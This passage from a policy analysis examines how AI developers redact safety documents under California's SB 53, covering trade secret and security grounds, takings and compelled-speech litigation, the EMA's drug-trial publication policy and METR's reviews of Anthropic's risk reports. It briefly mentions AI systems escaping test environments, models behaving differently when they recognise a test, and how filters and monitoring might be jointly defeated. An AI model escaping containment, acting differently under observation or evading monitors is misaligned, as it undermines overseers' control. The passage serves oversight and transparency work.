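The strongest trade secret claims mostly concern how the developer built the model. Claims over the model's scores and known weaknesses are weaker, and a reader judging a safety argument usually needs that information more than the architecture. In the invented Larch example, the developer would find it very hard to defend the number of volunteers who produced a passing plan as a trade secret.

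Scores for an unreleased model are a harder case because competitors cannot test the model, and a high score might reveal an ability that they did not know was within reach. The developer could reasonably withhold the exact score for a while. It would have less reason to withhold whether the model crossed the developer's own danger threshold, although even that could reveal something to competitors.

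Developers also have reasons for secrecy that fall outside the definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose the results of attempts to break their safeguards if the results reveal weak safety practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that withholding details about training data can protect intellectual property and security, but can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

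Outsiders struggle to tell these motives apart. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company that discloses information to prove it is a trade secret may destroy the secret, so most companies simply assert secrecy. A judge or regulator can solve this problem by reading the text in private, but only if they use that power.

Oregon's experience with drug prices suggests that giving California's Attorney General the unredacted text might change less than Hattingh hopes. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to explain large price rises to a state agency, which publishes what it receives but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports by May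 2020, more than four per report. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. When the court ruled, Oregon had not published any of the information claimed as trade secrets, even though the agency read every report and had an express power to publish. Many of the claims may have been valid.

### Details that would help an attacker

Text can be dangerous without being commercially valuable. For example, a developer has an excellent reason to redact which step in making a toxin a model helps with most, even though that information is worthless to a rival AI company.

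Someone who wants to misuse a model would benefit from knowing which prompts got past its filters, which subjects the filters cover poorly, or the exact score at which a filter blocks an answer. Someone who wants to steal the model's weights would want to know how the network that stores them is laid out, which employees can copy them, and how quickly anyone would notice the theft. Theft is especially serious because the thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

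An attacker gains much less from knowing how many people tried to break a safeguard, how long they worked, whether they were outsiders, and how often they succeeded. A high success rate might encourage an attacker to try, but anyone with access to the model can try anyway. These details are also among the most useful for judging the safety argument. A developer that cuts a whole section on security grounds should therefore be able to explain why it could not keep them and cut only the methods.

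### The case against hiding flaws

Computer security researchers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy obtained its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. An attacker may still find a flaw in a secret system, while outsiders who would have reported it don't get the chance. Publication also helps other designers avoid the same mistakes.

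This tradition allows companies to delay publication. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells the developer privately, then publishes after allowing time for a repair. Under SB 53, however, a developer that cuts a description of a flaw for security reasons does not have to restore the text after fixing the flaw.

The argument for openness is strongest when the developer can fix the problem. Suppose a filter misses dangerous questions in an uncommon language. The developer could retrain it, confirm the fix works, and then publish what went wrong. Instructions for making a toxin are different because no software update makes them harmless. A method for getting past safeguards may also work on several companies' models, so the first company to fix it could endanger the others by publishing before they have fixed it too.

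Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing software code improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. Publishing AI safety documents likewise helps only if people read them and act on what they find. These documents are long and have few qualified readers, but that is not a reason to withhold them.

### Announcing a weakness without describing it

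On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that is an extreme example of this problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not immediately threaten the public, and do not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

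The statement tells other organisations enough to move to the newer standards without revealing how the attacks work. Replacing cryptography takes a long time, so publishing the methods now would give attackers a head start over most defenders. The two companies are bringing their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the warning seriously. The US government, which received the findings in confidence, had also referred to them in an announcement on December 2. But the public cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

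The case for withholding the dates is weaker. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without knowing when the companies found them. There could be a real security reason to withhold the dates, because a date might help a hostile government work out how capable a model must be to find the same weaknesses. The companies could have avoided that risk by publishing only the number of days between discovery and report.

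Anthropic had been more open in July, when the findings were less dangerous. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The two announcements suggest a sensible rule, which is to publish the details when nobody can use them against a working system, and otherwise to publish what defenders need.

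### Trade secrets as property

A US state that wants developers to disclose more than they volunteer must also account for the Fifth Amendment, whose protection of property extends to trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case, the government's promise of secrecy mattered because Monsanto could reasonably rely on it when investing in its data. Once the promise no longer applied, Monsanto knew that the Environmental Protection Agency might disclose new data and chose to submit them anyway to get permission to sell its products. The Supreme Court did not forbid disclosure even of the data covered by the promise. It left Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government, so disclosure that amounts to a taking can still be lawful, though the government may have to pay for it.

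To decide whether a law takes a company's property, courts now usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic damage to the owner, the character and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. A company can also argue that a law takes its property outright, regardless of these factors, but Hattingh knows of no trade secret case where this has succeeded. Hattingh considers SB 53 fairly safe from a takings challenge because it concerns mass casualties and lets developers redact their trade secrets. A law that didn't allow such redactions would carry more risk.

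The Oregon drug case suggests that states have considerable room to publish trade secrets in the public interest. In *Stolfi*, PhRMA argued that publishing any trade secret under the law's public-interest exception would be an unconstitutional taking unless the state paid for it. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025, finding that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported it. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed with the majority on free speech but agreed that there was no taking. He reasoned that companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

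The ruling supports Hattingh's proposal to add such an exception to AI transparency laws, but PhRMA had challenged the law as a whole, and a company might do better by challenging the publication of one particular secret. Oregon's exception was also long-standing, whereas California would be adding one after developers had begun to rely on SB 53. The ruling may also be overturned. PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would prevent a drug manufacturer from ever bringing a takings claim. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June the Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case.

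### Forced speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends mostly on what kind of speech the law requires:

- For purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, courts apply a lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985). The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.
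- For other commercial speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going much further than necessary.
- For most other compelled speech, courts apply strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling interest and a closely fitted law, and it usually loses.

Safety documents contain both factual statements, such as a model's release date, and judgements on contested subjects, such as whether its remaining risk is acceptable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X at an early stage of its challenge to a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that a requirement to explain its view of acceptable catastrophic risk is similar.

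*Stolfi* is a better precedent for California. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain the factors behind a price rise. Although this involves some judgement, the Ninth Circuit treated the explanations as commercial speech because they concerned specific products on the market. The law survived intermediate scrutiny, so the court did not decide whether the lenient test applied. Judge Bea dissented from this part, arguing that making companies reveal their pricing strategy compels non-commercial speech.

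A transparency report on a model that customers can buy seems closer to Oregon's drug reports than to a social media company's views on hate speech. This reasoning applies less clearly to summaries of internal use, since the model may not be for sale. California could argue that those summaries go to an agency in confidence and do not require the developer to tell the public anything.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

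The most direct test so far concerns training data. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required generative AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

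xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property, compels its speech, and is too vague to follow. In its view, even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

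California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. Hattingh finds this persuasive. If xAI has invented a better rule for filtering data, it can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Hattingh also sees public value in the summaries. For example, they can help researchers judge whether a model was trained on the questions later used to test it, which would make its scores unreliable and seriously weaken a safety argument based on them. But Hattingh accepts that disclosure to a regulator, without publication, might serve some of the public interest.

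On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the takings claim as too abstract, since xAI first had to show that the required information was a trade secret.

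Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough to block the law in advance, but more specific evidence could change the result. xAI could try to submit that evidence under seal, so that the judge could read it but the public could not.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI reported, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the district court has paused the rest of the case.

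A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would matter less for SB 53, because that law already lets developers redact trade secrets. A ruling for xAI on compelled speech could matter more, because a developer with a right not to speak could object to writing the document at all. If California wins, companies can still claim secrecy, but they may have to support those claims with details about the particular secret.

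### Secrets that belong to someone else

Contractors' secrets are a problem for developers because SB 53's trade secret ground for redaction covers only the developer's own secrets. Confidentiality agreements add to the problem because they often cover more than trade secret law does. A contract might forbid a developer from revealing a contractor's prices or the contractor's criticism of a safeguard, even if no competitor could profit from the information.

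Martinez also points out that confidentiality agreements can discourage a developer from telling OES more than the law requires, even in a confidential filing. These agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law compels, but Martinez thinks this exception probably does not cover optional ones. Suppose a contractor tests an unreleased model and finds five alarming conversations. The developer has to send OES a summary of its risk assessment. OES would learn more from the conversations themselves, but the law does not require the developer to attach them, so doing so might breach the contract.

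The federal protection for disclosing trade secrets to officials would not solve this problem, because it covers reports of suspected legal violations, not routine risk summaries. The contract changes that Martinez recommends would solve it, because they cover disclosures that SB 53 permits as well as those it requires.

These changes don't have to make a contractor's test questions public. Martinez notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested keeping proprietary evaluation datasets private. A developer can do that and still publish the number of questions, their general subject and the model's score.

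Martinez also suggests that contracts could require a developer to notify the third party before disclosing that party's information, so that the party can take precautions. The notice period would have to be short, because a developer could not give 30 days' notice and still meet SB 53's deadlines for incident reports.

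## How withholding evidence changes a safety argument

The effect of a redaction on a safety argument depends on how much the argument relies on the missing text. A redaction can meet every legal test for a trade secret or a security risk and still leave readers unable to judge whether a model is safe, because it removes evidence the argument needs. Removing a whole page makes no difference to that judgment if the argument doesn't rely on anything in it.

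### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

A safety argument needs claims, evidence and reasoning that connects the two. Readers overlook the reasoning most easily. In the invented Larch example, the evidence was that five volunteers using the model wrote a passing plan for making a toxin, compared with two using a search engine. To conclude that Larch is safe to release, the developer also has to argue that the volunteers resemble the people who might misuse it, that four hours is long enough, and that a threshold of three times as many passes is sensible. If a report included every score but none of this reasoning, readers couldn't interpret the scores.

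Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a safety argument has to show that a system will not do something, even when people push it to. Most AI research instead shows that a system can do something, and successes are good evidence of that. In a safety argument the failures matter most, so a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that went wrong. A developer that publishes its pass rate but cuts the failures has withheld the more useful evidence.

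Some missing text is incidental. Readers of the Larch report can judge the test just as well without the name of the toxin. Other missing text is one of several pieces of evidence for the conclusion. If the developer shows that Larch lacks the knowledge to help a novice, cutting the results for its filters weakens the argument, but the conclusion can still hold. In other cases, the conclusion depends on the missing text.

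It can be hard to recognise how much a redaction matters when it removes evidence about whether two safeguards fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past a model's filter and a 10% chance of escaping the monitoring behind it. If the two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, the attacker's chance of beating both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the same tricks defeat both, the chance is 10% and the second safeguard adds nothing. If the developer publishes both failure rates but redacts the test of whether the same tricks defeat both, the redaction looks like a technical detail, but readers can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

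Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that a claim should go no further than the evidence reviewers can examine. In this example, the developer could still claim that each safeguard stops nine attackers in ten, but it could not expect the public to accept that the two together stop 99 in 100.

### A worked estimate

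A reader who cannot see the redacted test can still estimate the risk. The numbers here are illustrative. The reader puts the risk at 1% if the hidden evidence holds and at 10% if it does not, and is 80% confident that the developer has described it correctly. The estimate is the average of the two risks, weighted by that confidence:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

An external reviewer then reads the test in confidence and endorses it. If the reader finds the reviewer credible enough to raise that confidence to 95%, the estimate falls by almost half:

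0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

A review of the hidden evidence can decide whether a reader accepts the release, because it changes what they have reason to believe about the model, even though the model is the same. A reader who would tolerate a 2% risk would need to be about 89% confident in the hidden evidence. Their confidence is below that level before the review and above it afterwards, so they would first reject the argument and then accept it.

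The review matters much less when the hidden text does less work in the argument:

| Role of the hidden text | Risk if it holds | Risk if it does not | Estimate at 80% trust | Estimate at 95% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One support among several | 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| The conclusion depends on it | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.45% |

An endorsement justifies raising confidence from 80% to 95% only if the reviewer is at least 4.75 times as likely to endorse sound evidence as flawed evidence. A reviewer who endorses 95% of sound evidence and 20% of flawed evidence would just meet this threshold. If the reviewer endorsed half of the flawed evidence, confidence would rise only to about 88% and the estimate would be 2.05%, slightly too high for the reader with a 2% limit. An endorsement from a reviewer who endorses everything should not change the estimate.

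A refusal from the more careful reviewer would have a larger effect, cutting the reader's confidence to 20% and raising the estimate to 8.2%. But readers learn of a refusal only if the reviewer is free to publish it. If the developer can suppress a bad verdict, a missing review should worry readers.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the redaction tells the reader nothing about the evidence, which favors the developer. Suppose developers redact 30% of their sound evidence and 60% of their flawed evidence, because they are more eager to hide embarrassing results. A reader who was 80% confident that the evidence was sound should then drop to 67% after seeing that it was redacted, and the estimate rises to 4%. A specific note explaining the redaction can partly offset this effect, since it makes an innocent reason more plausible.

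Several redactions weaken a safety argument more than one does. If the conclusion depends on three hidden pieces of evidence and the reader is 80% confident in each, the chance that all three hold is only 51%, assuming they are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because a company that is careless with one test is more likely to be careless with the next.

The reader in the example also knows exactly how much is at stake, but real readers usually do not. An external reviewer could help by stating whether a redaction is material, usually without revealing anything sensitive.

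The largest omission is flaws that only a wider readership would notice. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flaws in their own field may catch almost none outside it. A specialist in testing AI might find nothing wrong with the Larch study, while a chemist might know a shortcut that makes the 40-step list a poor measure of success. If 200 outsiders read the report independently and each had a 1% chance of spotting the problem, the chance that at least one would spot it is about 87%. Hiring one better reviewer for a confidential review cannot reproduce this, because nobody knows in advance which expertise is needed to find the flaw.

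### The case for publication

The best reason to publish the evidence is that more people can then criticise the argument. Outsiders can check the regulator's judgement as well as the developer's, which matters because an official who has accepted an argument has some reason not to look for its mistakes. Singer and colleagues add in the Carnegie report that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. Confidential evidence can inform that policy only if the people who write it can get access.

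But publication does not guarantee that anyone will check. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result would be surprising if such checks were common. Medicine has had the same problem. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* cites research suggesting that few re-analyses of randomised trials have been published, and that entirely independent authors conducted only a minority of them.

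Publication also lets readers compare companies. If one developer repeats a test on every new version of a model and another tests only major releases, customers and officials can ask why. Practices are easier to compare than test scores, because companies use different questions and definitions of success. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that these choices often explain differences in how easily attackers seem to break each model. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish, which would make fair comparisons easier.

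Such comparisons can put pressure on companies that lag behind. Once several developers publish a particular result, others will find it awkward to refuse. At first, though, companies can also face pressure not to disclose, which is why Anthropic wanted a legal minimum. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, since the first company to adopt a stricter standard takes on a burden that its competitors avoid.

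The main objection to publication is that lawyers will shape any document that a court, an investor or a journalist might later use against the company. A developer that has to publish a prediction will prefer "we believe the risk is low" to "we expect this filter to fail about once in 500 attempts". At worst, this leads to "transparency washing", where a company publishes enough to look open but too little for anyone to test its claims. A 300-page report can be as hard to test as a two-page one. Readers can guard against this by asking whether any result in the document could have shown that the model was unsafe, and whether they would have learned of such a result.

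### The case for confidential filing

A developer writing only for a regulator can include details that would be reckless to publish, such as the prompts that got past its filters, the layout of its security systems and its plans for the next model. The regulator can check these details without exposing them to attackers or competitors.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because staff may write "we don't know why the model did this" to an expert official when they would never put it in a press release. This effect is easy to overstate. A regulator, unlike the public, can fine a company, so a cautious lawyer might worry more about the confidential document. After the escapes from test environments in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office confidential documents, which it still found insufficient.

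The value of a confidential filing also depends on who reviews it. An office with too few specialists may check that every heading is present without examining the reasoning. It may also rely on a company's goodwill for information, or employ people who hope to work at the company next. These problems can arise without corruption, and an official who meets the same capable safety team every month may come to see its assumptions as common sense.

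In the terms of the worked estimate, confidential filing gives one reader, the regulator, much better evidence, while publication gives many readers worse evidence. Neither is always better, because the regulator is better placed to find a flaw in sensitive details, and the public is better placed to find one that lies in the reasoning or takes unusual expertise to see.

### What happened when Europe published drug trials

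Medicine is a useful test case because the same documents moved from confidential filing to public disclosure. Drug companies write clinical study reports on the design, results and side effects of each trial. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, by researchers who had tried to assess the flu drug Tamiflu, describes how companies traditionally shared these reports only with regulators. Few outside researchers had heard of them.

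In October 2016, EMA, the drug regulator in the PTC case, began publishing clinical data under its Policy 0070. Companies may propose redactions to protect commercially confidential information, but they must justify each one. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency reviews the proposals and publishes the final version with a labelled black box over each commercial redaction. EMA's default position is that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential.

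The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first 54 applications, which ran to more than 1.3 million pages. Companies proposed redactions for commercial reasons in 28 of the applications. They made 454 requests, and the agency refused 76% of them. The published documents contained commercial redactions on 134 pages, or 0.01% of the total.

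EMA's reasons for refusal suggest that many companies had asked for secrecy out of habit. EMA refused 345 requests, some for more than one reason. The most common reason, given for 216 requests, was that the company had not properly justified the redaction. For 172 requests, the information was already public, and for 57, EMA cited the public interest.

The 109 requests the EMA accepted were mostly about the exact composition of a product, laboratory methods and future development plans. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a developer's training methods and its plans for the next six months, but usually not its test results. The rule would resemble Hattingh's proposal to let California's Attorney General contest redactions. The EMA figures suggest that such a review could remove many weak confidentiality claims.

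#### What outsiders learned

The published reports gave researchers much better information about side effects. Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron (2021), in *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports*, compared the reports on EMA's website with public trial registers and journal articles for 42 trials of 13 cancer drugs. All 37 available study reports gave the number of patients who had a serious adverse event, while journal articles gave it for only 16 of the 32 trials that had them. The number of deaths due to adverse events was in 34 of the study reports, and in the articles for 12 of the 32 trials.

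In 18 of the 20 trials where the researchers could compare the study report with the articles, the two gave different numbers for patients who stopped treatment because of adverse events. Different cut-off dates could explain some of the gaps, so this doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. But a reader who had only the article could not have known that the numbers differed.

Earlier research had shown that such differences can affect how good a drug looks. Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, reviewed 13 studies that used trial reports obtained before the policy took effect. One found that published data had overstated the benefit of the antidepressant reboxetine over a placebo by up to 115%. Ferran and Nevitt warn that some of the drug companies disputed the methods, and that most of the studies in their sample changed earlier conclusions. A more typical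 re-analysis might therefore find nothing wrong.

#### What the cuts still removed

The 0.01% figure covers only commercial redactions, so it understates how much companies removed. They also removed personal data, and in 27 of the 54 applications they fully redacted every case narrative, the account of what happened to an individual patient. EMA's guidance was to anonymise these narratives rather than remove them, but it left companies to choose the method.

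Summary tables cannot replace patient narratives. In a re-analysis of data on the drug duloxetine that Ferran and Nevitt describe, a patient's "nervous breakdown" was coded as a mental disorder. Eight adverse events in five other patients appeared only in the narratives. An accurate table can still obscure how serious an event was, much as a model's pass rate can obscure an alarming conversation.

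TranspariMED's *Comparing regulatory transparency in Europe, the United States and Canada* summarises a study that found regulators' redactions generally did not stop readers interpreting the evidence. That is probably true of the main results but less so of rare harms. The paper also shows why an AI regulator would have to review every ground for redaction. If it checked trade secret claims strictly but accepted public safety claims without question, developers could relabel trade secret redactions as public safety ones.

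#### Who read the reports

In a 2017 survey of people who used the European Medicines Agency's website, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the drug industry and 14% were academic or scientific researchers. Some industry readers used the site to watch competitors, which supports companies' complaint that publication helps rivals. The respondents chose to take part, so the true shares may differ.

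Academics were slow to use regulatory documents. In a 2016 survey of Cochrane review authors, who combine the evidence on medical treatments, 85% of respondents had not considered using them, according to Ferran and Nevitt, though only about 2% of those invited responded. Still, a few readers can be enough to catch a mistake. The day after EMA published one application, a member of the public noticed that the redactions were see-through, and the agency removed the documents within hours.

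#### The effect on candour

Publication also gave companies a reason to write less. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised leaving confidential information out of the report as the safest way to stop EMA publishing it.

*Developing the Clarity and Openness in Reporting*, a manual for people who write drug study reports, recommends handling patients' data carefully from the start so that later redaction is easier, but it insists that this must not limit the evidence available for the licensing decision. Drug companies can't leave out much evidence to make redaction easier, because an international guideline sets out what a study report contains and a regulator will not approve a drug without enough evidence. California has no similar requirement for AI safety documents.

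#### The limits of the comparison

The EMA reviews a drug's evidence before approval and can demand more, whereas the AI Office cannot delay a model's release until it has finished reading the developer's evidence. Publishing a drug trial report also rarely creates a safety risk, while a description of a model's weaknesses might help someone exploit them. The commercial concerns in the two industries are more alike. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* records drug companies' fear that competitors could use copies of their reports to win approval in other countries. AI developers may have more to lose because they rely heavily on secrecy, but that is a reason to protect their methods rather than every result.

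Policy 0070 also took enough resources to run that EMA suspended it. Publication stopped at the end of 2018 because the agency was moving from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic prolonged the interruption for most medicines until 2023. Publication has since recovered, and EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports 5,370 documents from 92 applications that year. A regulator under strain may still postpone publication before its other duties.

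### Ways to combine publication and confidentiality

#### A regulator that reviews each cut

An AI regulator could copy EMA's system. The developer would file the full text, propose cuts and publish whatever the regulator did not allow it to remove. This would take staff time and delay publication. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024), a presentation by the head of EMA's publication team, sets out a review period of up to 84 days for each set of documents. EMA also planned to publish older applications only on request, because the whole backlog would take too many resources.

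AI documents would be much quicker to review. EMA's first 54 applications averaged about 24,000 pages each, while a long system card has a few hundred. Finding officials who can tell whether a sentence about biology or model security is dangerous would be harder. If they wrongly refused a redaction, the disclosure could be impossible to undo, so a developer would need a quick way to appeal before publication.

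#### Tiers with vetted readers

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers for research papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would publish the evidence by default. If publishing it would create a material risk, they would show it to a confidential panel, which would state publicly whether it was adequate. If even the panel could not see the evidence, authors could still mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

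That last rule takes almost no effort to administer and deals directly with hidden evidence that a conclusion depends on. Developers would dislike it most for tests involving nuclear or biological weapons, where secrecy may be unavoidable. They could still argue to government officials with the right clearance that the model is safe, but they could not ask other readers to treat the result as established.

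The panel is much more expensive. Vishwarupe and colleagues want five to seven members, either academics with no ties to the developers or staff of government AI safety institutes. Members would serve three-year terms and stand aside from any case involving people they had worked with in the previous five years. The panel would also need secure facilities, legal agreements and records of who opened which file. The pilot would therefore handle at most five papers per conference cycle. The Code's drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. If regulators used the same model for safety documents, one report a year from each company would meet or exceed the capacity of a panel that size.

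Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude some of the best reviewers. Looser rules might be acceptable if the panel had members from several fields and published dissenting opinions. These measures would recover some of the benefit of a wider readership, but not the chance that an outsider notices something the panel missed.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, with a separate procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information. More levels would let developers match secrecy to risk more precisely, but would also create more borderline cases to argue about.

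#### Delayed release

Some information needs to stay secret only for a time, such as a security flaw that the developer later fixes or a test method that competitors later match. In addition to its five-year retention rule, California could require developers to restore each redacted passage on a set date unless they can show that the reason for redacting it still applies.

The main drawback is that the evidence arrives too late to influence the original release. Under Policy 0070, EMA initially aimed to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a drug, but in the sample of cancer trials the median wait between the end of EMA's procedure and publication was 1.21 years. After a similar delay, a developer may already have replaced the frontier model that the evidence describes.

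Evidence released late would still help readers decide how far to trust the developer next time. The 80% in the worked estimate was an assumption. Readers would have good reason to raise it if a developer restored 20 redacted passages and all of them proved as harmless as it had said, and reason to lower it a lot if several had hidden bad results. Toxin recipes and similar details should never be published, so the rule would need permanent exceptions and someone to police them.

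#### Reproducibility standards

A result is reproducible if someone else can repeat the test and get a similar answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the least reproducible. They want authors to list every safety claim in a paper, the evidence behind it and who may see that evidence.

Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, whether the test conditions were realistic, which safeguards were on and how uncertain the results are. In one invented example, the researchers keep a set of 2,400 dangerous prompts confidential. They still disclose that they had switched off the safeguards, had not measured the error rate of the AI system that scored the answers, and had not checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. These disclosures could let a reader find serious weaknesses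 in the argument without seeing the prompts.

Writing this list might take several hours per paper, which is very little compared with the work of testing a frontier model. Repeating the tests would be far more expensive, because outsiders would need computing power, specialist staff, access to the same version of the model and, for sensitive tests, secure facilities.

Under this proposal, a company can still avoid a conference's rules by publishing a system card on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues hope that the prestige of peer review will persuade companies to comply, but a company with a weak result has little reason to seek peer review. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the same list in every system card. This would be the easiest of these reforms to adopt first, because it would show readers how the argument is structured even where the evidence has to stay secret.

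## What outside reviewers found behind the redactions

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has read several of Anthropic's safety documents in full and published its opinion of the parts the public cannot see. Its reviews are the best available evidence on whether developers cut text that matters to a safety argument. Most of the reviews concern Anthropic, which invited METR to review its documents and has had some control over what METR publishes.

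### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to meet legal and contractual obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety, or people's privacy. These grounds are broader than the five in California's SB 53. Anthropic's list is not exhaustive, and it includes "confidential business information", which is similar to the ground that industry groups failed to get added to SB 53.

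Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version. It also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. It added the disclosure requirement in July 2026 and noted that its previous Risk Report had already met it.

Anthropic also limits which of its own staff see the full text. At least 200 employees receive it, and everyone else with regular clearance receives a minimally redacted version. Before July, Anthropic's policy committed it to giving the full text to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information may be material to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share across a growing company.

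In a full external review, the reviewer receives everything except text that Anthropic cannot lawfully share or would lose legal rights by sharing. The reviewer then answers four questions about the redactions:

1. scope: what kind of text did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. justification: does the reviewer agree with the published reasons?
3. balance: do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
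4. materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The materiality question covers only points on which the reviewer disagrees with Anthropic. A reviewer who accepts a conclusion because of secret evidence could therefore truthfully answer that no redaction is material, even though public readers, who can't see that evidence, have much less reason to accept the conclusion.

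Anthropic has to commission a review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic made compulsory review less likely by clarifying that a constant overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

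A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. But only the company decides whether a model is highly capable. The company could redact every test result on biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review, as long as no model in the report had crossed the threshold for automating research.

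The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review, because its power to do so does not depend on the two conditions. The review may be private, in which case the trustees would get a second opinion but the public would learn nothing from it. The Trust had not yet requested a review when Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

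METR's reviews so far have taken place under several different arrangements:

| Review | Subject | What METR could read | Anthropic's control over METR's text | Changes it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, other internal documents and staff answers | A check for confidential information | None |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, an internal critique and written answers | Redaction and veto | One minor point reworded |
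| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | Extra evidence on that section, and material from the March review | Redaction and veto | None |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | None |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August Risk Report and in a separate assessment | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction | In the assessment, most of the evidence METR found most informative |

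### The first review, of Claude Opus 4

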